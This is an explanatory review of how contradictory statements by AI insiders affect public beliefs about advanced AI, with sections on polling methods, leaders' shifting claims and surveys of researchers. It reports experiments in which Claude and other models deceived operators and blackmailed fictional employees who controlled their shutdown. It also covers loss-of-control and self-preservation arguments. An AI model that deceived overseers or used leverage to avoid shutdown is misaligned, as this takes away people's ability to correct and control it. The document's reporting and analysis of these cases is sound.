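# How conflicting statements from AI insiders shape public beliefs about advanced AI

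## Insiders, signals and ways of measuring public belief

The people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) make public claims about how soon it will match human abilities and how dangerous it could become. They often contradict one another, and some contradict themselves. Few listeners can independently check these claims, so public beliefs about advanced AI depend partly on which speakers people hear and how they interpret the disagreement.

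The disagreement was unusually clear in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, backed the call the same day, as Murphy reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, disagreed. About a week later he told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026).

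The two positions overlap a little, so people who saw only the headlines saw a sharper disagreement than the speakers' own words show. Huang's figure of zero applied to a single year, and in the same interview Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate. The 2030 date came from an Anthropic whistleblower, whose warning Martindale (2026) covered in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. Amodei's essay warned of a nearer and initially smaller danger: within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting. A disagreement remains, because Huang had already called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

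### Who speaks, and about what

An AI insider is someone whose knowledge of AI comes from building or researching it. Insiders are company leaders such as Amodei and Huang, current employees, former employees and academic researchers. The employees include the 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Veiga's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes two former Anthropic safety researchers who went public with their fears days before Amodei's essay. Presidents and newspaper columnists who talk about AI are not insiders. Insiders may not be neutral, because many have a salary, shares or a reputation that depends on what the public comes to think.

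A signal is a statement or action from which the public can infer what an insider believes. Signing a letter, resigning, and staying to continue building are all signals. One insider can send conflicting signals. The commentator Dave Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei called for slower progress. Listeners may give extra weight to a statement against interest, meaning a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. It is debatable whether Amodei's essay was such a statement. A slowdown would delay Anthropic's products, but Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader may have less to lose from a slower race than its rivals do.

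Insiders often argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but they use the term differently. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey about twenty years ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic now each use a working definition of AGI that suits their own plans. When a research team announced in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early advanced model, critics mostly agreed with the team about what the model could do but disputed whether that counted as AGI. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites as one sign that the term is unsettled.

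The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND largely drafted by language models and checked by its authors, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two insiders whose dates for "AGI" are sixty years apart may therefore disagree only about what the term means. But Sarma and colleagues also observe that even when the definition stays fixed, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

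Most warnings about extinction concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked for the probability of extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, set no deadline, and told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in would give a lower figure without that assumption. The deadline matters too. Huang's zero for 2030 is compatible with a P(doom) of 10% over the century, although few people who heard it on television would have drawn the distinction.

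Risk perception is how likely and how serious people judge a danger to be. A person may think an AI takeover is very unlikely and also think nothing could be worse. A survey question about "worry" combines these two judgements into one answer.

### Belief, trust and what people want done

Contradictory statements could change what people believe about AI, whom they trust, or what they want done about it. Reports on public opinion often treat these outcomes as one, but they can change independently. The columnist Karpf, for example, agreed with Amodei that a commercially driven race makes serious harm from AI more likely, but argued that people should stop trusting Amodei with so much power.

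Trust in a speaker depends on source credibility, which is how competent and how honest the audience thinks the speaker is. An audience can lose confidence in one of these qualities but not the other. For example, listeners may be sure that the head of an AI company understands the technology but doubt everything that person says about its dangers.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to relate perceived risk, trust and policy support. It uses a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that covered trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies, and support for policies ranging from slowing development to outright bans. People who saw more risk or trusted the government were more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology were less inclined to support restrictions.

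If the same pattern held in 2026, a public fight between company heads could raise support for regulation without frightening anyone, by lowering trust in the companies. A fight that lowered trust in government would tend to reduce that support. Both predictions go beyond the data, because Bullock and colleagues measured associations at a single point in time. People who already want a ban may report distrusting the companies for that reason.

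Surveys of the US public cover several themes unevenly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists these as awareness and use, trust in AI, views of the laboratories, attitudes to regulation, expected dates for milestones, and concern about risks. A headline that Americans are "worried about AI" could be based on nearly any of them, and an answer on one is weak evidence about the others.

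### What a contradiction could do to its audience

Suppose a person hears that one company head wants to slow down AI because it is dangerous and that another calls such fears irresponsible. The person could plausibly react in at least five ways.

1. Alarm. The warning sticks and the denial does not, or the person takes the quarrel itself as a sign that nobody is in control. Risk perception rises.
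2. Cancelling out. The two claims offset each other, and the person ends up roughly where they began, perhaps less sure.
3. Distrust. The person decides that both speakers are talking their own book. Huang invited this reaction by attributing the warnings to "ulterior reasons", and a listener can as easily apply it to a man who sells the chips.
4. Political filtering. The person sides with whichever speaker their own political camp favours. Huang has influence with the Trump administration, as Axios noted, so American listeners have a party cue ready to hand.
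5. Not noticing. The person never hears about the exchange, or hears one half of it and so meets no contradiction at all.

These are hypotheses, and different people may react in different ways to the same exchange. The reactions are also hard to tell apart in survey results. Alarm should raise the national average on a question about AI risk, but the other four can all leave it unchanged. Under political filtering, Democrats and Republicans may move in opposite directions by equal amounts. Distrust may show up only in answers about the speakers. Not noticing the statements and having them cancel out produce the same results unless the survey asks respondents what they heard.

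Conflicting statements can leave the public's average belief unchanged while moving individual beliefs a good deal towards the middle. For example, a listener who splits the difference between P(doom) estimates of zero and 20% ends at 10%, which is a rise for someone who started at 2% and a fall for someone who started at 30%.

### Four research designs

Researchers have four main ways of finding out which of these reactions occurs, and each leaves something out.

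| Design | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Estimates what a whole population thinks, and tracks it if the wording stays the same | Cannot show what caused an opinion |
| Survey experiment | Isolates the effect of a message, because chance decides who sees it | Forces people to read messages they might never meet, and usually measures the effect at once |
| Content analysis | Counts what the media published and whom they quoted | Does not measure what audiences noticed or believed |
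| Before-and-after comparison | Follows change around a real event | Cannot separate the event from everything else that happened |

A poll puts questions to a sample chosen or weighted to resemble a population. With a random sample of 1,000, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the margin on a change between two such polls is over four. A three-point move after a televised interview may therefore be due to chance. The choice of sample can matter far more. Kestin and Soares compared three groups' responses to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of US voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among people who came to a Harvard talk on AI and extinction in March 2026, 93% agreed before the speaker began. These groups came from different populations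 and were surveyed at different times, so the gaps between them do not show a trend.

A survey experiment shows different messages to randomly assigned groups and compares their answers. Studying contradiction takes four groups: one reads a warning, one a denial, one both, and one neither. If the average P(doom) were 10% among people who read neither, 16% after the warning alone and 8% after the denial alone, the warning would have added six points and the denial would have subtracted two. If the two effects add up, people who read both should average 14%. An average of 18% would mean that the contradiction had added four points, which would support the alarm hypothesis. Without the group that reads both, the experiment can measure persuasion but not the effect of contradiction. Few experiments have tested conflicting statements about AI this way, and much of the argument about their effects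 rests on experiments in other fields. A survey experiment also cannot show how many people would fail to notice the statements in everyday life, because it puts them in front of participants.

Content analysis examines what texts contain, a step that experiments skip. Researchers draw a sample of texts, write rules for classifying them, and usually have two or more people apply the rules independently to check that they agree. A coder reading Martindale's article might record that it set the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI against Huang, President Trump and the Chinese authorities, along with each speaker's role and stance. Enough such records can help reveal false balance, which is coverage that gives two sides equal room although most experts favor one. Establishing false balance also requires a survey of experts to find out how their opinions divide.

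At the Harvard talk, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average P(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

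Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can meaningfully shift risk perceptions. People did change their answers, but the study's design cannot show why. It had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. The audience had chosen to attend, many people filled in only one of the two surveys, and some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. That speaker, Soares, was also one of the study's two authors. Although Kestin raised opposing views, the audience never heard a second insider flatly deny the danger, so the result is better evidence about persuasion than about how people respond when insiders contradict each other.

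National polls taken before and after a news event have the same problem on a larger scale. Between August and October 2026, Americans could have heard about Amodei's essay, Huang's interview and President Trump's rejection of new AI regulation, and any of these could have caused a change in the polls. Pollsters could at least separate people who had heard the conflicting statements from those who hadn't by interviewing the same people each time and asking which statements they had heard.

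## What AI insiders have said, and where their statements conflict

A pollster needs to know what insiders have said before asking people which conflicting statements they have heard. By August 2026, four kinds of conflict were already on record. Insiders had contradicted one another, some had contradicted their own earlier statements, some had acted in ways that seemed inconsistent with their warnings, and employees had publicly disputed their companies' statements about safety.

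### Insider against insider

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories listed are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics whose research underlies modern AI, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI researcher, had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign (IT Brew, 2023). In October 2024 LeCun told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." Two months later Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years.

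In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described the LeCun position, which he opposes. On this view, AI systems will do what people train them to do, and they have no more source for an urge to rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei answered with laboratory experiments in which Anthropic's own model Claude had deceived its operators and had sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its off switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same. But Amodei also rejected the opposite view, that powerful AI will inevitably seize control, as a "vague conceptual argument" that its believers mistake for proof. That puts him between LeCun and people like Nate Soares.

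Insiders also disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". *Time* contrasted this with the more sceptical views of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Two months later Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*, reported that company heads were promising human-level AI soon while many researchers saw marketing spin. But the disagreement does not follow company lines neatly, as Suleyman's doubts show. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", his preferred term, could be as little as one to two years away.

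Insiders who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. According to the Future of Life Institute, so did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement with Hinton and Bengio, wrote in January 2026 that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. People who sort insiders only by whether they are worried will group Bengio with Amodei and miss this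 disagreement.

Even the signatories interpreted the statement differently. It uses the word "prohibition", but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

### One speaker over time

Altman's use of the word AGI is the easiest change of position to trace, because he gives so many interviews.

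- Late 2024. He told the start-up investor Y Combinator that AGI might arrive in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).
- December 2024. AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", he told a New York Times conference, in remarks that Heath reported for The Verge.
- Early January 2025. OpenAI knew how to build AGI.
- 20 January 2025. With rumours spreading online that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, he wrote "nor have we built it" and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported.
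- August 2025. AGI was "not a super useful term", he told CNBC, whose report Newsio (2025) carried.
- December 2025. AGI "kinda went whooshing by", he said on a technology podcast, and he proposed that everyone accept this and move on to defining superintelligence. Windows Central printed the passage.
- Early 2026. "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," he told Forbes. A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* carries both remarks.
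- July 2026. AGI was very close and the model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, he said on an investment podcast, which 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, summarised for a Chinese financial news site.

The two statements of January 2025 look like a reversal but are compatible, because a company can know how to build something it has not yet built. It is harder to reconcile the December 2025 statement that AGI had already whooshed by with the statement the following July that it was close. OpenAI's charter gives a definite meaning to AGI, which is systems that run largely on their own and do better than people at most work of economic value. A speaker who kept to that definition could be wrong about whether AGI had arrived, but would not need a spiritual sense of the word. Like Altman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has used the term vaguely. On 3 September 2026 he welcomed reporters to "the AGI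 era" while calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) mocked the performance in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Altman's public statements about AI's dangers also changed. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. In August 2026, on a podcast about company founders, he said that the industry had communicated badly by dwelling on risks and neglecting benefits, and that forecasters should revise their views because the predicted doomsday had not happened. He still voiced worries about concentrated power and loss of control, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview. Headlines were less balanced. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported that he regretted making the technology seem "scary".

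### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei's two long essays of 2026 each contain a warning and a promise, so they are hard to classify as optimistic or pessimistic.

In January he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, with some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and many times faster than people. He listed five dangers. The AI might act on hostile goals, or help terrorists build weapons, especially biological ones. A government or company might use it to seize power. It might wreck the labour market, and he predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The fifth danger was the indirect effects of such rapid change. He wrote that a competent security official would probably describe the situation as the most serious national security threat in a century.

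In the same essay he told readers to avoid "doomerism", said that nothing in it should convey certainty or even likelihood, and judged humanity's odds to be good if it acted carefully. He saw "a hugely better world" beyond the danger. His policy requests were modest compared with the danger he described. He wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China to give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to proceed more carefully. He thought stronger action might become necessary, but only if there were stronger evidence of imminent danger than existed then.

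By June, Amodei thought the evidence of danger had arrived, and he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here". His main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed security specialists. He now wanted the US government to regulate advanced models as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He still expected very rapid economic growth and many new medicines, and he asked regulators to approve drugs faster.

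In five months he had moved from supporting disclosure rules to supporting government power to stop a release, and in September he would call for the whole industry to slow its pace. The September essay looks like a reversal when read beside "fundamentally untenable". But it is partly consistent with his January essay, where he had allowed for "a slight moderation" in speed and said that stronger evidence would justify stronger measures. Readers who saw only one quotation from each month would not know about that condition.

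### Words against deeds

The 2023 statement drew attention because of who signed it. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, many of whom were building AI themselves. Listeners could fairly ask why anyone who believed the statement would keep building the technology.

The 2023 sentence required nothing of its signatories. An open letter a few weeks earlier had called for a pause in development, and many of the leading figures had declined to sign it. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the new 22-word statement had hardly more nuance but dropped the call for a pause. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 did make a demand. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories and presented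 the statement as building on its own sentence of 2023. The company executives whom the Future of Life Institute names as signatories are Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and Peng Zhang. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 sentence but did not sign the 2025 statement, which would have stopped their main line of research.

Leaders who build advanced AI while warning that it could cause extinction are not necessarily insincere. Amodei argues that if one company stops, others will build the same system nearly as fast, so a worried developer does more good at the front of the field than outside it. A person could believe that and still fear extinction. But the argument is also convenient, since it justifies each company doing exactly what its investors want, and outsiders cannot tell from conduct alone whether a leader accepts it because it is true or because it is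 useful.

Financial interests add to the suspicion. Altman told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI had no idea how it would make revenue. He said it had made investors "a soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the industry, opened a study of AI business models with this story.

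### Companies against their own staff

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than three weeks later, an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared. Eleven of its thirteen signers were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names, according to Tech Newsday's *Employees say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are hiding dangers from the public* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the signers included both current and former employees.

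In the letter's text as VentureBeat published it, the signatories wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the likelihood of different harms, but have "only weak obligations" to tell governments and none to tell the public. They argued that because companies also have a financial motive to avoid oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, presented the same passages to the US Senate's judiciary committee that September.

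OpenAI replied that it was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The reply did not address the central charge, since a company can have the safest systems on the market and still withhold what it knows about their risks.

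The public is less able to judge this kind of conflict than a dispute between Hinton and LeCun. Those two argue largely from published research, and other scientists can weigh in. When employees say that a company is withholding information, outsiders would need that information to judge the claim. Six of the signatures were anonymous, which suggests that some insiders expected speaking openly to hurt them.

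### Four explanations

Insiders may simply be uncertain. If so, they should hedge, and they should disagree even when they share a background and have little to sell. Hinton and LeCun's disagreement fits this fairly well, although LeCun worked for Meta at the time and Hinton had left Google. Amodei hedged in his January essay, writing that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined, and his shift between January and June looks like a response to evidence. The forecasters Sarma and colleagues described, who were far apart on the same data, also fit. Uncertainty explains Altman's statements less well. He gave up the word AGI in August 2025 because progress had made the concept harder to define, which is different from being unsure when it will arrive.

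Shifting definitions of AGI explain much of Altman's record and much of the disagreement about timing. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, wants a system that learns better than people from far less material than they read. He and Agüera y Arcas disagree about what to call AGI, which was also the critics' dispute with the "sparks" claim.

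Differing definitions explain only some of the conflicts, as the argument over superintelligence shows. The Future of Life Institute defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Amodei objected to stopping because of rival countries, and different wording would not remove that objection. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether machines will turn on people, regardless of what the machines are called.

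Speakers may also fit their words to the audience. On 20 January 2025, for example, Altman told excited followers on X to lower their hopes. The next day he stood in Washington with President Trump and the investor Masayoshi Son to announce a huge programme of AI data centres, and Son told the press that AGI was coming "very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with that quotation. Altman did not say this himself, but the event raised the hopes he had tried to lower the day before. Inside OpenAI, where the audience was staff and recruits, the talk was even more excited. Fortune reported that the head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!"

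Amodei's essays are harder to explain this way, because he put the warning for lawmakers and the promise for investors in one public document, where each group could read both. Reporters also pick out the pairs of statements that clash most, so a collection like this one makes speakers look more two-faced than a full record of their statements would.

The public hears only from insiders who choose to speak. Satisfied employees have little reason to write open letters, and dissatisfied ones may be afraid to. The views of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter are therefore weak evidence of what most of their colleagues thought, and so is their colleagues' silence. The form of a statement also affects who signs it. The heads of three rival companies signed a single sentence that made no demands, but they did not sign a call for prohibition. Amodei complained that in 2023 and 2024 "some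 of the least sensible voices rose to the top" through social media, and a sceptic could say the same of the loudest optimists. This kind of selection can make a field look split into two camps when most of its members hold views somewhere in between, and only surveys of researchers can show how many do.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics charge that claims of imminent AGI are sales talk. Hanna, a sociologist, and Bender, a linguist, argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that companies define it to suit their finances. They also argue that its promise of endless abundance helps executives collect billions and avoid accountability. Altman's 2019 "soft promise" to investors is good evidence for this charge, as is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, in which AGI used to be a trigger.

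The other charge is that warnings of catastrophe are also advertising, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous. Parts of Amodei's June essay can be read that way. As proof that AI had become hazardous, he wrote that his own company's model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". That claim gives lawmakers a reason to regulate, but it might also persuade a bank choosing a security tool to buy the model. In January he also said that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it spent speaking up for AI regulation and export controls. He meant this as reassurance that candour need not hurt a company, and it had not visibly hurt Anthropic, although a valuation reflects sales and expected growth far more than essays.

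Amodei replied in June, but mostly to a different complaint, from others in the industry who said AI had a public relations problem and needed "better marketing". He rejected this "completely". He wrote that people worry because they correctly see real risks, and that public concern in response to honest warnings is democratic accountability. Two months later, Altman made roughly the same complaint that Amodei had rejected. The complaint is evidence against the critics, since company leaders who thought warnings sold products would be unlikely to criticize one another for giving them. Warnings could still attract investors and engineers while repelling the general public, in which case both the critics and the industry leaders who complained would be partly right.

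The stronger rebuttal is what some of the warners ask for. Hinton and Bengio want a prohibition, which no company would choose as an advertisement. The "right to warn" signatories attacked the firms whose products the warnings supposedly promote. Amodei asked for a government power that could block Anthropic's own releases. The suspicion that Anthropic favors regulation because a market leader can bear it more easily than its challengers fits poorly with two state disclosure laws the company supported, in California and New York, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That suspicion is more plausible when applied to large competitors, since testing rules might slow a close rival as much as they slow Anthropic.

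Even a proven commercial motive would not make a warning false. Oil companies profit from saying that people need energy, which is true. The charge that warnings are marketing affects how much a listener should infer from the mere fact that Amodei or Altman said something. It matters much less for Claude's blackmail in the laboratory, which other researchers can try to reproduce.

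## Surveys of AI researchers and how much they disagree

Most AI researchers never write an open letter or appear on television, so surveys are the main way to learn what they think. The largest long-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part (2,778 people). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers, which are now three years old. Grace's *FAQ* of October 2025 mentions a 2024 round whose results had not yet come out.

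Researchers can disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and what governments and companies should do about it. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 may think it will be safe, and one who thinks AGI is dangerous may still oppose a slowdown.

### When advanced AI will arrive

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey. Individual answers varied widely and depended considerably on how the question was asked. People asked how likely this was by certain years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away.

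The date for the full automation of labour, 2116, is strangely late, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The gap between the two dates was more than sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have thought harder about obstacles when answering the labour question, which came after questions about truck drivers and surgeons.

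More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI did arrive by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The question set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform a strong professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost.

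The panel forecast the year when most panelists would agree that AGI existed, which is slightly different from forecasting when AGI will exist. This kind of question is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers spotted an error in how it reported a similar question, which asked what share of panelists would choose each of several scenarios.

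Company leaders such as Amodei warn that superintelligence is imminent, but the vast majority of forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) were for much slower progress. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

The gap is weak evidence that the leaders are wrong, because researchers have often underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large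 collection of AI-generated mathematics, which Klainerman (2026) discusses in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

### How dangerous it will be

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Nearly every respondent answered a general question about the long-run effects of human-level AI and one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

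| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" effects of human-level AI, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

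A median doesn't show how widely answers vary. If 49% of researchers answered zero, 49% answered 50% and the rest answered 5%, the median would be 5%, the same as if everyone had answered 5%. The real answers are less extreme but still spread out. On the general question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% and 38% gave 10% or more, so only about a fifth gave an estimate near the median. On the second question in the table, the mean was 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares note, because some researchers gave very high estimates.

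In the third row, the median probability of extinction from loss of control is 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI in general. This is illogical, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The share of people who gave at least 10% differed by only four percentage points, which could be chance, but people like round numbers, so this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A newspaper could honestly have reported either figure. Wording can matter far more outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk fell by almost six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that the surveyed researchers meant such tiny numbers, since they could have answered 0% or 1%.

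It is also unclear which outcomes respondents feared, because the direct questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. Grace acknowledges that some people wrote in outcomes other than extinction. The headlines mentioned only extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they were variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

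Critics object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, declined to take part because several questions told respondents to assume that human-level AI would be built. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the framing of the questions undermined the findings. In their view, asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other worries.

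O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

The 3% and the 5% are compatible because the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. When Grace and colleagues asked the 2023 respondents to rate eleven scenarios, misinformation also ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since they counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk.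 The four categories total about 10% at most, because one answer could fall into several of them.

Experts also disagree about the main danger when they choose from a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 27%.

### Why researchers differ about the danger

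For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated and believed people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

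The people who worried least were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the warnings. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better communication should begin with these concepts.

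Another possible explanation for the result is that researchers who find the arguments weak have little reason to learn their vocabulary, while safety researchers learn it at work. Field's sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged. Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers in the 2023 survey who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

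The two clusters overlap. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

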